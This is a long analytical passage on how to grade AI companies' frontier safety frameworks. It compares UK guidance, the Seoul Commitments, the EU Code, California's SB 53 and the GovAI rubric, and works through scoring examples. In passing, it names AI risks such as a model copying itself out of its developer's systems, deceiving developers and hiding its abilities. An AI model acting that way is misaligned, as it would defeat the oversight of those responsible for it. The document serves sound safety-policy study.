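Graders can take their criteria from government documents instead of expert surveys. Two groups of researchers used guidance that the UK published in October 2023, and others have since compared company documents with the EU Code. An official text has an authority that a survey or a think tank's rubric lacks. But the UK did not write its guidance as a marking scheme, so using it as one produces some odd results.

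### The UK's "potential menu"

The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* a few days before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit. It had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, and the guidance was meant to help readers understand and compare them. The government called the guidance a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies, and that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

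Six of the nine areas came from commitments that many leading companies had already made in July 2023, such as testing models and reporting on them. The government added misuse prevention, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which covers what companies now put in their safety frameworks. It lists seven practices for capability scaling:

- assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring it
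- set risk thresholds in advance
- commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk
- adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready
- share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies
- set up internal accountability and external verification

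Each of these includes more detailed suggestions. For example, a company should tie its thresholds to "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It could also set lower buffer thresholds, so that it acts before a model reaches the most worrying level. To prepare for a pause, it might warn customers that it could reduce their access. The government also accepted that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough for predefined tests to catch every risk, so companies might need to consider other evidence, such as expert forecasts.

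MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that most of the government's requests were fine but that independent risk assessments were missing. The guidance does encourage companies to let outsiders test their models and verify that the companies follow their policies. But the company still judges a model's overall risk, so it could do well against the guidance without anyone else judging that risk.

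### Forty-two practices and 84 points

Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had used the guidance's full menu of 42 practices as a grading standard. The group of 15 researchers described these as best practices that companies should be following, and compared them with the statements that six companies had published for the summit. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

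| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling (framework still in preparation) |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling (referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy) |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling (policy not yet published) |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
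| Meta | 48% | F | Model weight security and misuse prevention |

None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst-case misuse scenario. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought might mean the practice was too vague. They recommended that the government tighten such wording, that companies publish their capability scaling policies as a priority, and that governments regulate to ensure best practice.

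Their headline finding, that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, is slightly inaccurate because 82% is the share of points scored, and a "maybe" earns half marks. Anthropic's score works out at about 69 points out of 84, which a company could get by clearly meeting only 27 practices (64%) and possibly meeting the other 15.

Counting every practice equally is a bigger problem for anyone interested in safety frameworks. The seven capability scaling practices are worth 14 of the 84 points, so a company with no framework could score zero on all seven, get full marks on everything else, and finish with 83%, slightly ahead of Anthropic. Google DeepMind got 75% without having published a framework. This is a reasonable result for a review of company safety policies as a whole, but reading the scores as grades for frameworks would be a mistake.

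Some marks also depended on how well a company answered the government's request. Anthropic seems to have taken the questions about data to cover only user data, so it didn't describe how it audits its training datasets. Amazon's response was short. Either company might have been doing more than it wrote down. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues call their work a rapid review, and published the spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see how the totals changed.

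### A closer look at the highest scorer

Anthropic had done particularly well on capability scaling because it was the only one of the six companies with a published policy. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, then checked that policy against the finer detail of the same guidance.

Four researchers counted 27 detailed recommendations in the capability scaling part of the guidance. Each chose six that they thought essential, meaning that any framework without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. Eight recommendations got support from at least half the group. The researchers combined the two on thresholds, which left seven topics, and assessed each in writing instead of scoring it.

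They liked several things about Anthropic's policy. It combined forecasts of what future models could do with tests of current ones, and required tests during training every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power. It committed the company to pause if safeguards weren't ready. It also set targets for some safeguards, so Anthropic couldn't satisfy the policy just by following a list of procedures.

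But Anderson-Samways and colleagues found gaps in most of the seven areas. The policy limited monitoring after release to automated detection, and they wanted people to monitor too. It mentioned consulting governments only about loosening Anthropic's own restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe. They recommended telling governments whenever a model crossed a set threshold. They also wanted outsiders to scrutinize individual test results as well as test methods, starting one safety level earlier than Anthropic planned.

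Anderson-Samways and colleagues mainly criticized the policy's thresholds. Anthropic would move a model to AI Safety Level 3 if it brought a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, but experts could easily disagree about what is significant. For Level 4, the company tentatively suggested the point at which AI became the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues interpreted this as the point at which the risk from AI equalled the risk from everything else, so the threshold would rise with the risk from other sources. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI could add nearly another 10% before reaching Level 4.

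They proposed absolute limits instead, taken from industries where one accident can kill many people. In a survey of such limits, the maximum tolerated frequency for events with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. They suggested setting the Level 4 threshold somewhere in that range and the Level 3 threshold a hundred times lower. One estimate puts the chance of a non-AI bioweapons disaster on that scale at more than 1% a year. A model could therefore add about 1% a year before it reached Anthropic's suggested Level 4 threshold, which is a hundred times more than the most lenient limit in the survey.

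The argument against relative thresholds is strong. The exact numbers are less certain because they depend on a rough estimate of the non-AI risk, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues call them very tentative. They wanted a government or industry body to develop standard thresholds eventually. The UK guidance suggests that companies define acceptable risk but doesn't give a figure, so the researchers had to find the numbers elsewhere.

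Neither study covers current frameworks, so the 82% mark applies to documents that companies no longer use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after the first review, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that both groups examined.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In one respect, the Seoul Commitments are a fairer standard than the UK guidance, which was advice. Companies agreed to the commitments, so a grader can hold a company to its own promise. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the commitments in eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

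The first outcome is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. A company should assess risk throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how its safeguards will keep risk below them, and say what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. In extreme cases, it commits not to develop or deploy the model. It should also keep investing in its ability to do these things.

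The second outcome, accountability, is covered in a single paragraph, in which companies promise to keep their commitments, develop and review their internal governance, and assign people and enough resources to the work.

The third outcome is appropriate transparency to outsiders. Companies should publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could satisfy this commitment by explaining that none do.

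Still, the commitments are demanding enough that some frameworks fail them. METR counted three signatories whose frameworks had no capability thresholds and four whose frameworks had no conditions for halting development. Missing capability thresholds don't prove that a company broke its promise, because a threshold can be based on something else, such as an estimate of risk. Missing halting conditions are harder to excuse, because the signatories explicitly promised not to develop a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

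### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU rules for frameworks are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's are in SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two documents cover many of the same subjects.

| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tiers of risk, how the company uses them and why | How the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
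| Safeguards | An outline of what each tier would require | How the company mitigates catastrophic risks |
| Outsiders | Whether and how outside input affects decisions to go ahead | How the company approaches third-party assessment |
| Governance | Who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risk | How the company approaches internal governance |
| Updates | How the company will update the framework | How the company approaches updates |
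| External standards | The framework must be at least state of the art | How the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice |

The two columns look alike, but California mostly requires a company to describe its approach, while the EU Code often requires it to justify that approach too. The Code also has some unusual requirements. A company must say when in a model's life it will run extra, lighter tests, and explain the timing. For each risk with tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions.

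The frameworks also have different readers. Californian developers must publish theirs, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as an annual duty. Under the EU Code, a company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming its framework. An outside grader may therefore see less of a European framework than the regulator does.

New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework and broadly resembles SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of the bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a "substantial factor" in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it. SB 53 has no such qualifiers. These qualifiers affect what a framework has to cover, because a catastrophe can be worth preparing for even if it isn't probable. Graders using the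 New York law should work from its final text, since commentary from 2025 may describe requirements that legislators later changed.

### One threshold under four texts

For example, the invented company from earlier, which worries about its model helping a beginner make a pathogen, could write a vague threshold or a precise one. The vague one is "our experts judge that the model gives significant help", and the precise one is "the model answers 60% of our questions about failed experiments correctly".

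Both would probably satisfy SB 53. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the law aims to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess their thresholds. A company that relies on its experts' judgement can be transparent about that.

The vague threshold does badly against the UK guidance, because two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether the help was significant. The precise threshold does well, though it lacks the buffer below 60% and the consultation with outsiders that the government would also have liked.

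The Seoul Commitments are less strict about the form of a threshold, which a company can base on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. But it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, which again counts against the vague version. The company should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and a company that states only a figure of 60% has done neither.

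The EU Code requires the most. Risk tiers for the main dangers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, so the vague threshold would not qualify. The precise one isn't enough on its own. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and the invented model scored 64%, so the company would have to define a higher tier. The company would also need a safety margin in case tests miss some of the model's ability or users get around the safeguards, and it would have to argue that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

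None of the four texts specifies whether 60% is the right number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, even under the EU Code. CSET defends this arrangement on the grounds that a company has to define its tiers in advance and so can't adjust its tolerance just before a launch. That is slightly too generous, because the Code lets companies update their frameworks. A company could still raise 60% to 70% before a launch, but it would have to record how and why in a changelog and show the new version to the AI Office.

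### Comparisons with the EU Code

The EU Code has become the obvious choice for new comparisons, but most of them don't assign grades. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched passages from more than a dozen companies' frameworks and other documents to each safety measure in a draft of the Code. It is expressly not an assessment of legal compliance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies with the final Code's measures on matters such as who decides whether to release a model.

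A harsher review, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, found every company well below emerging standards such as the EU Code. Companies failed on basics including measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards. This fits the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave, but the review didn't only compare frameworks with the Code. It also graded companies on other conduct, including whether they train on users' conversations by default.

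These comparisons date quickly too. The Future of Life Institute used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced three months later.

### Is an official text a good standard?

The best reason to use a government document as a grading standard is its legitimacy. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, so a company with a low score can reply that it never agreed to meet them. A company that signed the Seoul Commitments can't say that, and SB 53 binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 turned a patchwork of voluntary promises into legal duties, with penalties, for roughly five to eight companies.

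An official text should also make grades easier to compare, since everyone can start from the same list, but in the two UK studies it didn't settle how strict to be, which mostly determines a grade. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues singled out Anthropic's policy for praise on capability scaling. Just over four months later, Anderson-Samways and colleagues used the same guidance and found gaps throughout the policy. The findings don't really contradict each other, because the first group asked whether Anthropic had adopted a practice such as setting thresholds, while the second asked whether the thresholds were any good.

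Official texts are also less independent of the companies than they appear. The UK guidance included practices that some companies were already following, and Anthropic had published its policy five weeks earlier. As the first company with such a policy, Anthropic unsurprisingly did best on a list that included responsible capability scaling. Stelling and colleagues note that legislators also drew on company frameworks, and technical standards may do the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with existing risk management standards to recommend what future standards should contain. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate such standards, so a company could earn credit for following a standard that began as its own policy.

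Researchers who write rubrics sometimes also write the official texts. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the GovAI rubric, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the EU chapter. This is a good use of his expertise, but it means a criterion that appears in both documents has less independent support than it seems to.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was also shaped by negotiation. In an accompanying statement, the independent experts who led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs describe several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and other experts, as well as difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They still think the chapter is the best framework of its kind in the world, and it is clearly more demanding than the other texts here, at least on thresholds. But a grader who copies its requirements also copies the compromises, usually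 without knowing which requirements the drafters would have made stricter if they could.

A good law can also be a poor measure of a framework's quality. If SB 53 makes companies disclose how they set thresholds, the public can see and criticise weak thresholds, which is useful. But a grader who gave full marks for disclosure would give them even to a company whose thresholds were weak.

The EU Code works better as a grading standard because it often requires companies to give reasons, and a grader can judge whether those reasons are good. It also requires companies to review their own frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and sooner if something has seriously undermined the framework. In each review, the company must assess whether its processes are appropriate for the risks its models pose, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those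 processes.

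## How do effectiveness, adherence and assurance divide the question of quality?

The EU Code's yearly review covers whether a framework suits the risks and whether the company follows it. These questions need separate grades, because a company can follow an unsuitable framework or ignore a suitable one. Researchers proposed two lists of criteria in 2024, and the earlier one mostly combines the two questions.

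### Titus's nine criteria

The list comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which Titus wrote in 2024 to advise NIST, the US standards agency. Titus proposed that a framework should:

1. cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet
2. state how much risk the company accepts, as a likelihood and a severity
3. define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible
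4. describe in detail how the company will test its models
5. commit in advance to specific safeguards for each threshold
6. make sure those safeguards would really deal with the risks
7. set up governance that makes the company keep its commitments
8. include a way to update the framework regularly
9. make most test results and methods public for models above the lowest level of risk

Titus meant these criteria to describe a robust framework and to show companies where theirs fell short. Titus adapted them from the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI and from a blog post by METR (then ARC Evals), but described them as aspirational and said that no existing framework met all or most of them.

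Titus then assessed the two companies' frameworks against each criterion in words, without scores. Neither company had said how much risk it would accept. Anthropic described its tests for autonomous behaviour in impressive detail, but described its tests for misuse much more vaguely.

Titus criticizes OpenAI's first framework on the sixth criterion. The framework promised that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, the company would add enough safeguards to bring the risk down to "high". But one sign of critical risk was the model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems despite the security in place. Titus points out that the other safeguards would be useless against such a model, and that a more cautious company would not train or keep a model that came close to this level. OpenAI had committed to safeguards in advance, as the fifth criterion requires, but the commitment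 would not have worked.

Titus also worried that a company could follow the text of a framework and ignore its spirit. Yet of the nine criteria, only the seventh is mainly about whether the company will keep its promises, and only the ninth is mainly about what outsiders can see. The other seven mostly concern the plan itself. If a grader counted how many criteria a framework met, a company with a good plan and no intention of following it could score seven.

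### The GovAI rubric

Alaga and colleagues' rubric divides the quality of a safety framework into effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether third parties can confirm the other two). The rubric has seven criteria under these categories, and 21 indicators make the criteria more concrete.

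| Category | Criterion | What the grader wants to know | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if something went wrong or changed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it has promised? | Difficulty of the commitments, the developer's competence, resources committed |
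| Adherence | Compliance | Will its staff follow the framework? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the people responsible do their jobs? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the framework and the reasons for it? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders check it? | Expert review, audits of the commitments |

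In the example of the invented company that worries about its model helping a beginner make a pathogen, the framework is credible if the test and the filter could plausibly lead to fewer successful attacks, preferably with some evidence that the filter stops real beginners. It is robust if the company acts before the model becomes dangerous, has a second safeguard in case the filter fails, tries to break its own process, and revises the framework when it learns something.

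A framework can have credibility without much robustness, or the reverse. For example, a single excellent filter may be credible protection against the attacks the company has thought of, but the framework isn't robust if nothing else would stop an attacker who gets around that filter.

The three adherence criteria cover different reasons a company might break its promises. The company may have promised something it can't do, such as building a filter when nobody knows how. It may be able to build the filter, but give bonuses for launching on time and none for delaying. Or everyone may want to follow the framework, but the person in charge of it has two staff, no computing budget and no power to overrule the product manager. "Compliance" here means compliance with the company's own framework, not with the law.

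A grader gives each of the seven criteria one of six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The 21 indicators help the grader choose these grades but are not graded separately.

### Doing well on two categories and failing the third

Suppose the company sets its threshold at 95% correct answers instead of 60%, even though a model could give a beginner dangerous help at a much lower score. The company tests every model on schedule, publishes its threshold and all its results, and pays an independent auditor, who confirms that it follows the framework exactly. The framework requires so little that it is easy to follow. The company deserves high grades for adherence and assurance, but the framework does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

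Now suppose the threshold is sensible and the safeguards are good, but the company releases a model that has crossed the threshold without adding the filter. If the auditor reports this publicly, outsiders know what happened. Effectiveness and assurance are both high, but the pathogen risk is as bad as if there were no framework.

A company could also have a good framework, follow it carefully and publish nothing. People would be safer, but nobody outside could tell this company from one with an empty framework. Governments could not decide whether to step in, and rivals tempted to cut corners would have no reason to believe this company wasn't doing the same. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that showing competitors that a company uses its safeguards could reduce the pressure to race.

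Homewood and colleagues point out that without assurance, even senior managers, board members and staff on other projects may not know whether their own company is following its framework.

### Strict promises and promises a company will keep

The categories are distinct, but improving one can make another worse, and the main conflict is between effectiveness and adherence. A promise to stop development until safeguards are ready would protect people well if the company kept it, but it is also one of the promises a company would most want to break. A promise to "consider additional safeguards where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, but it guarantees little protection.

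For example, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also moved some of its hardest promises, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind less careful companies and lose its ability to do safety research.

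Two researchers at GovAI were initially rather negative about this, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they noted that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar safeguards. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

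The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) seems to disagree, since it recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. If the chance was close to zero, the change removed very little protection, but if it was one in three, the loss was large.

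Suppose a strict framework would keep risk acceptable with 90% probability if the company followed it, but there is only a 30% chance that it will. A modest framework would work with 60% probability, and there is an 80% chance that the company will follow it. The chance that the company follows its framework and risk stays acceptable is then 48% for the modest framework and 27% for the strict one. The comparison also depends on what happens if the company breaks the strict framework, which these figures leave out.

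But a company that breaks its framework may still do something useful. For example, it might delay the launch for one month instead of three, and the risk might still be acceptable. Call the probability that the risk is acceptable after the company breaks its framework *b*, and assume it's the same for both frameworks. The chance of acceptable risk is then 27% + 0.7*b* under the strict framework and 48% + 0.2*b* under the modest one, so the strict framework is better whenever *b* is above 42%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a strict promise isn't necessarily worse just because the company probably won't keep it.

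A strict promise could raise *b*. The GovAI researchers say that if Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy, it would have faced a lot of public scrutiny and possibly action from regulators. A company that expects this may do more to reduce the risk, even if it won't pause. Releasing a model after admitting in a report that the risk is too high probably wouldn't provoke the same reaction.

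However, strict promises can make a company's own statements less reliable. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive is a serious problem for assurance, so a framework that requires strict action after bad test results needs better protection against the company finding excuses to call them good.

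Assurance can conflict with effectiveness too. Titus warns that attackers could exploit full details of how a company tests its models and reduces their risks. Homewood and colleagues add that reviewers with access to sensitive information could leak it or use it themselves. They cite someone who found a weakness during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to access a bank's customer data. These risks are reasons to limit who sees which details, but they are weak reasons to keep the whole framework secret.

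Openness to revision counts towards a framework's robustness, but it also lets a company raise a threshold just before a launch. A grader should therefore look at how the company makes changes and whether it explains them, as well as whether it can make them.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. The simplest is a survey, in which experts read the framework and grade it on each criterion. A survey can include people with very different backgrounds, and it shows how much they disagree. If half of them give an A for credibility and half give an F, knowing about that split is more useful than knowing that the average lies between a C and a D.

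The experts in a survey usually see only what a company publishes or chooses to tell them. From that, they can judge whether the framework is clear and roughly how hard it will be to follow, but not whether the safety team gets the computing power it needs or whether managers ignore its warnings.

The Future of Life Institute's panel for grading companies is the closest thing to a real survey of this kind. According to Fortune (2025), the reviewers for the December 2025 edition used public material and, for the five of eight companies that returned it, a questionnaire. The top three companies got a C+ or a C overall and the rest got Ds or a D-, but these grades covered companies' safety work in general.

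The summer 2026 edition of the Index also gives letter grades to companies' safety frameworks. The panel used the Institute's own criteria rather than the GovAI rubric, though some of the complaints are similar. The Index finds that even the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, clear decision authority and independent audits. These are roughly problems of effectiveness, adherence and assurance, respectively.

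A Delphi study would let the experts revise their grades after reading each other's reasons. One expert might give the company an A for promising to halt development and miss an exception two pages later, which another expert's comment would point out. But the group would still have only the same documents, and experts may move towards the majority just because it's the majority. A Delphi study also takes more of the experts' time.

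An audit is the only one of the three methods in which a grader gets inside the company. Homewood and colleagues describe four kinds of information that a reviewer could use:

- structural information about how the company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts
- procedural information about how it puts its policies into practice, such as internal reports
- operational information about whether staff carry out those procedures, for example from interviews
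- technical information about its models and computer systems

A panel working from public documents gets mostly the first kind of evidence and some of the second, but the third matters most for judging compliance and empowerment. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management. Other employees may censor themselves, so interviews are imperfect evidence too.

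Audits have a different weakness in assessing effectiveness. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough for the risk. An auditor could watch the filter stop 99 out of 100 attempts and confirm that the company has kept its promise. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether 99 is enough, and it's debatable whether anyone can yet judge that reliably.

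The three methods would work better together. An auditor could establish the facts about incentives, staffing and past decisions, and a panel of experts could then use those facts to grade the framework. That would be expensive and require the company's agreement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks are limited. Most frameworks are recent, there is little public information, and no standardised external audits exist.

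Nobody seems to have published grades for a real framework using the GovAI rubric. Alaga and colleagues include a table of sample grades, but they are for invented frameworks, not those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that Alaga and colleagues had proposed the rubric without applying it. They said the same of Titus's list, which is slightly unfair because Titus did use it to compare two real frameworks.

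### Averaging and multiplying the grades

Averaging the seven grades can give a respectable result to a framework that would do nothing about the risk. Graders will be tempted to do this because seven letters are hard to put in a headline. If F counts as 0, E as 1, and so on up to A as 5, a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five averages 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, which is between a C and a B. The five As mean only that the company follows the framework faithfully and lets everyone check that it does.

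This happens because good grades on one criterion can make up for bad grades on another. A simple average also gives adherence the most weight, since it has three of the seven criteria. Effectiveness has two, so it counts for less than a third of the total.

Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories instead. The same framework then gets 0 × 5 × 5 = 0. This makes sense for effectiveness and adherence, because a useless plan protects nobody even when the company follows it, and a good plan protects people only to the extent that the company follows it.

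The table compares the two methods for four invented frameworks. Each category score is the average of its criteria's scores, and taking the cube root of the product of the three category scores puts the result back on the scale from 0 to 5.

| Framework | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average of seven criteria | Cube root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F on both effectiveness criteria, A on the rest | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 0 |
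| F on credibility only, A on the rest | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| C on everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| E on both assurance criteria, A on the rest | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The second row shows that multiplying doesn't fully solve the problem. This framework has no credible way to keep risks acceptable, yet it gets the equivalent of a B. Within the effectiveness category, its A for robustness makes up for its F for credibility before the grader multiplies the category scores. A grader scoring each criterion separately could easily give those two grades, although it's doubtful that a framework could deserve both. To prevent this, the grader could use the lower grade as the category score or multiply within the category as well.

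The zero also depends on how the grader turns letters into numbers. If F counts as 1 and A as 6, the first framework's product is 1 × 6 × 6 = 36, and its cube root is 3.3, slightly better than a D. Its average rises to 4.3, which is still between a C and a B. Anyone who multiplies grades therefore has to decide whether an F means "poor" or "none at all", because the choice between 1 and 0 greatly changes the result.

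It's less clear that assurance belongs in the multiplication. If a company has an effective framework and follows it in secret, people are still protected, but an F for assurance would bring its score to 0, the same as a company with no safeguards. Multiplying all three grades measures how much outsiders should rely on the framework, not how safe it makes us, and a grader who does this should say so.

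The better solution is usually to publish the three category grades separately. Readers could still argue about the total, but they would see where a framework had failed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a rubric for countries' AI policies, similarly scores innovation and safety provisions separately, so that good marks for one can't make up for bad marks for the other. Stelling and colleagues helpfully publish scores for each of their four dimensions, but their overall scores are weighted averages, so a high score on one dimension can still offset a low score on another.

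### What a grade leaves open

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations, one of which is that the criteria are not equally important. They have no precise weights for comparing, say, credibility with transparency. Multiplying the categories avoids choosing weights between them, but it has other consequences, as the table shows.

Several of the criteria are also hard to measure objectively, and neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart. Two careful graders could agree on every fact about a safety team's budget and still disagree about whether to give a C or a D for empowerment. Six grades allow finer comparisons than pass and fail, but a one-letter gap between companies may reflect who did the grading.

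Grading well also takes a lot of expertise in AI safety. This is a problem for assurance, because many of the people with that expertise work at AI companies or used to. A panel of only outsiders might misjudge whether a safeguard would work, and a panel of only insiders might grade too leniently. A panel with both is sensible, provided that the grader publishes the panelists' disagreements.

The list of criteria may also be incomplete. Titus points out that some risks could come from many companies' systems together, much as climate change comes from everyone's emissions. Such risks are hard to place in the rubric, and they could keep growing even if each company had an excellent framework for its own models. Titus concludes that frameworks can't replace public policy.

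The last limitation is that a company can't learn much from its grades about what to do next. Stelling and colleagues make a similar complaint about both lists from 2024, writing that criteria such as robustness and clarity "identify important properties but leave open what practices would satisfy them". If the invented company gets a C for robustness, it won't know from the grade whether to lower its threshold, add a second filter or test the first one harder.

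The complaint is partly fair. The robustness indicators point to safety margins, redundancies and stress testing, so the company would have some idea where to look. But they don't specify how large the margin should be or how many safeguards are enough. Stelling and colleagues made their 65 criteria narrower for this reason, and they expect a framework that scores well on these criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too.

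Nobody seems to have tested that expectation, and there is good reason to doubt that it holds for credibility. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well on their criteria with thresholds that are too high to catch dangerous abilities. On the GovAI rubric, that company's framework should get a poor grade for credibility, however carefully it describes the thresholds.

Homewood and colleagues describe the same choice for auditors. A reviewer can judge a company against its framework as written, or first turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. The list makes reviews more consistent, but someone has to choose the controls, and a company can implement all of them without achieving the framework's purpose. Broad criteria leave more room for bias, but they also let a grader notice when an unlisted safeguard works or a commonly listed one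 doesn't.

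## Which risks should a framework cover?

A framework can have excellent safeguards against pathogens and do nothing about a model that hides its abilities from its developer. To judge coverage, a grader can check whether the framework lists the known catastrophic risks, whether it gives good reasons for leaving any out, and whether the company looks for risks nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues include all three checks in their 65 criteria, and most of the twelve companies they graded scored poorly on all of them.

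### Known risks and missing ones

The checklist of known risks has four domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including through automated AI research. A company gets more credit if it splits loss of control into specific problems, such as a model copying itself or deceiving its developers. It can also make up for a missing domain by justifying the omission with research, its own threat modelling or the views of named experts.

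| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies omissions | Looks for unknown risks before release | Measures against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
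| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 25% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

Nine of the twelve companies track between two and four domains, and only Google DeepMind covers all four. Yet OpenAI, which left out manipulation, scores higher on the first two columns combined (63% to Google DeepMind's 43%) because it gave better reasons for its omissions. Google DeepMind's 10% for justification is odd, because a company seems to earn full credit on the checklist if it covers everything and breaks down loss of control. The graders may have found its breakdown not detailed enough.

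The first two columns make up only a tenth of a company's total score, so a company with a short list of risks doesn't directly lose many points.

### Reasons for leaving a risk out

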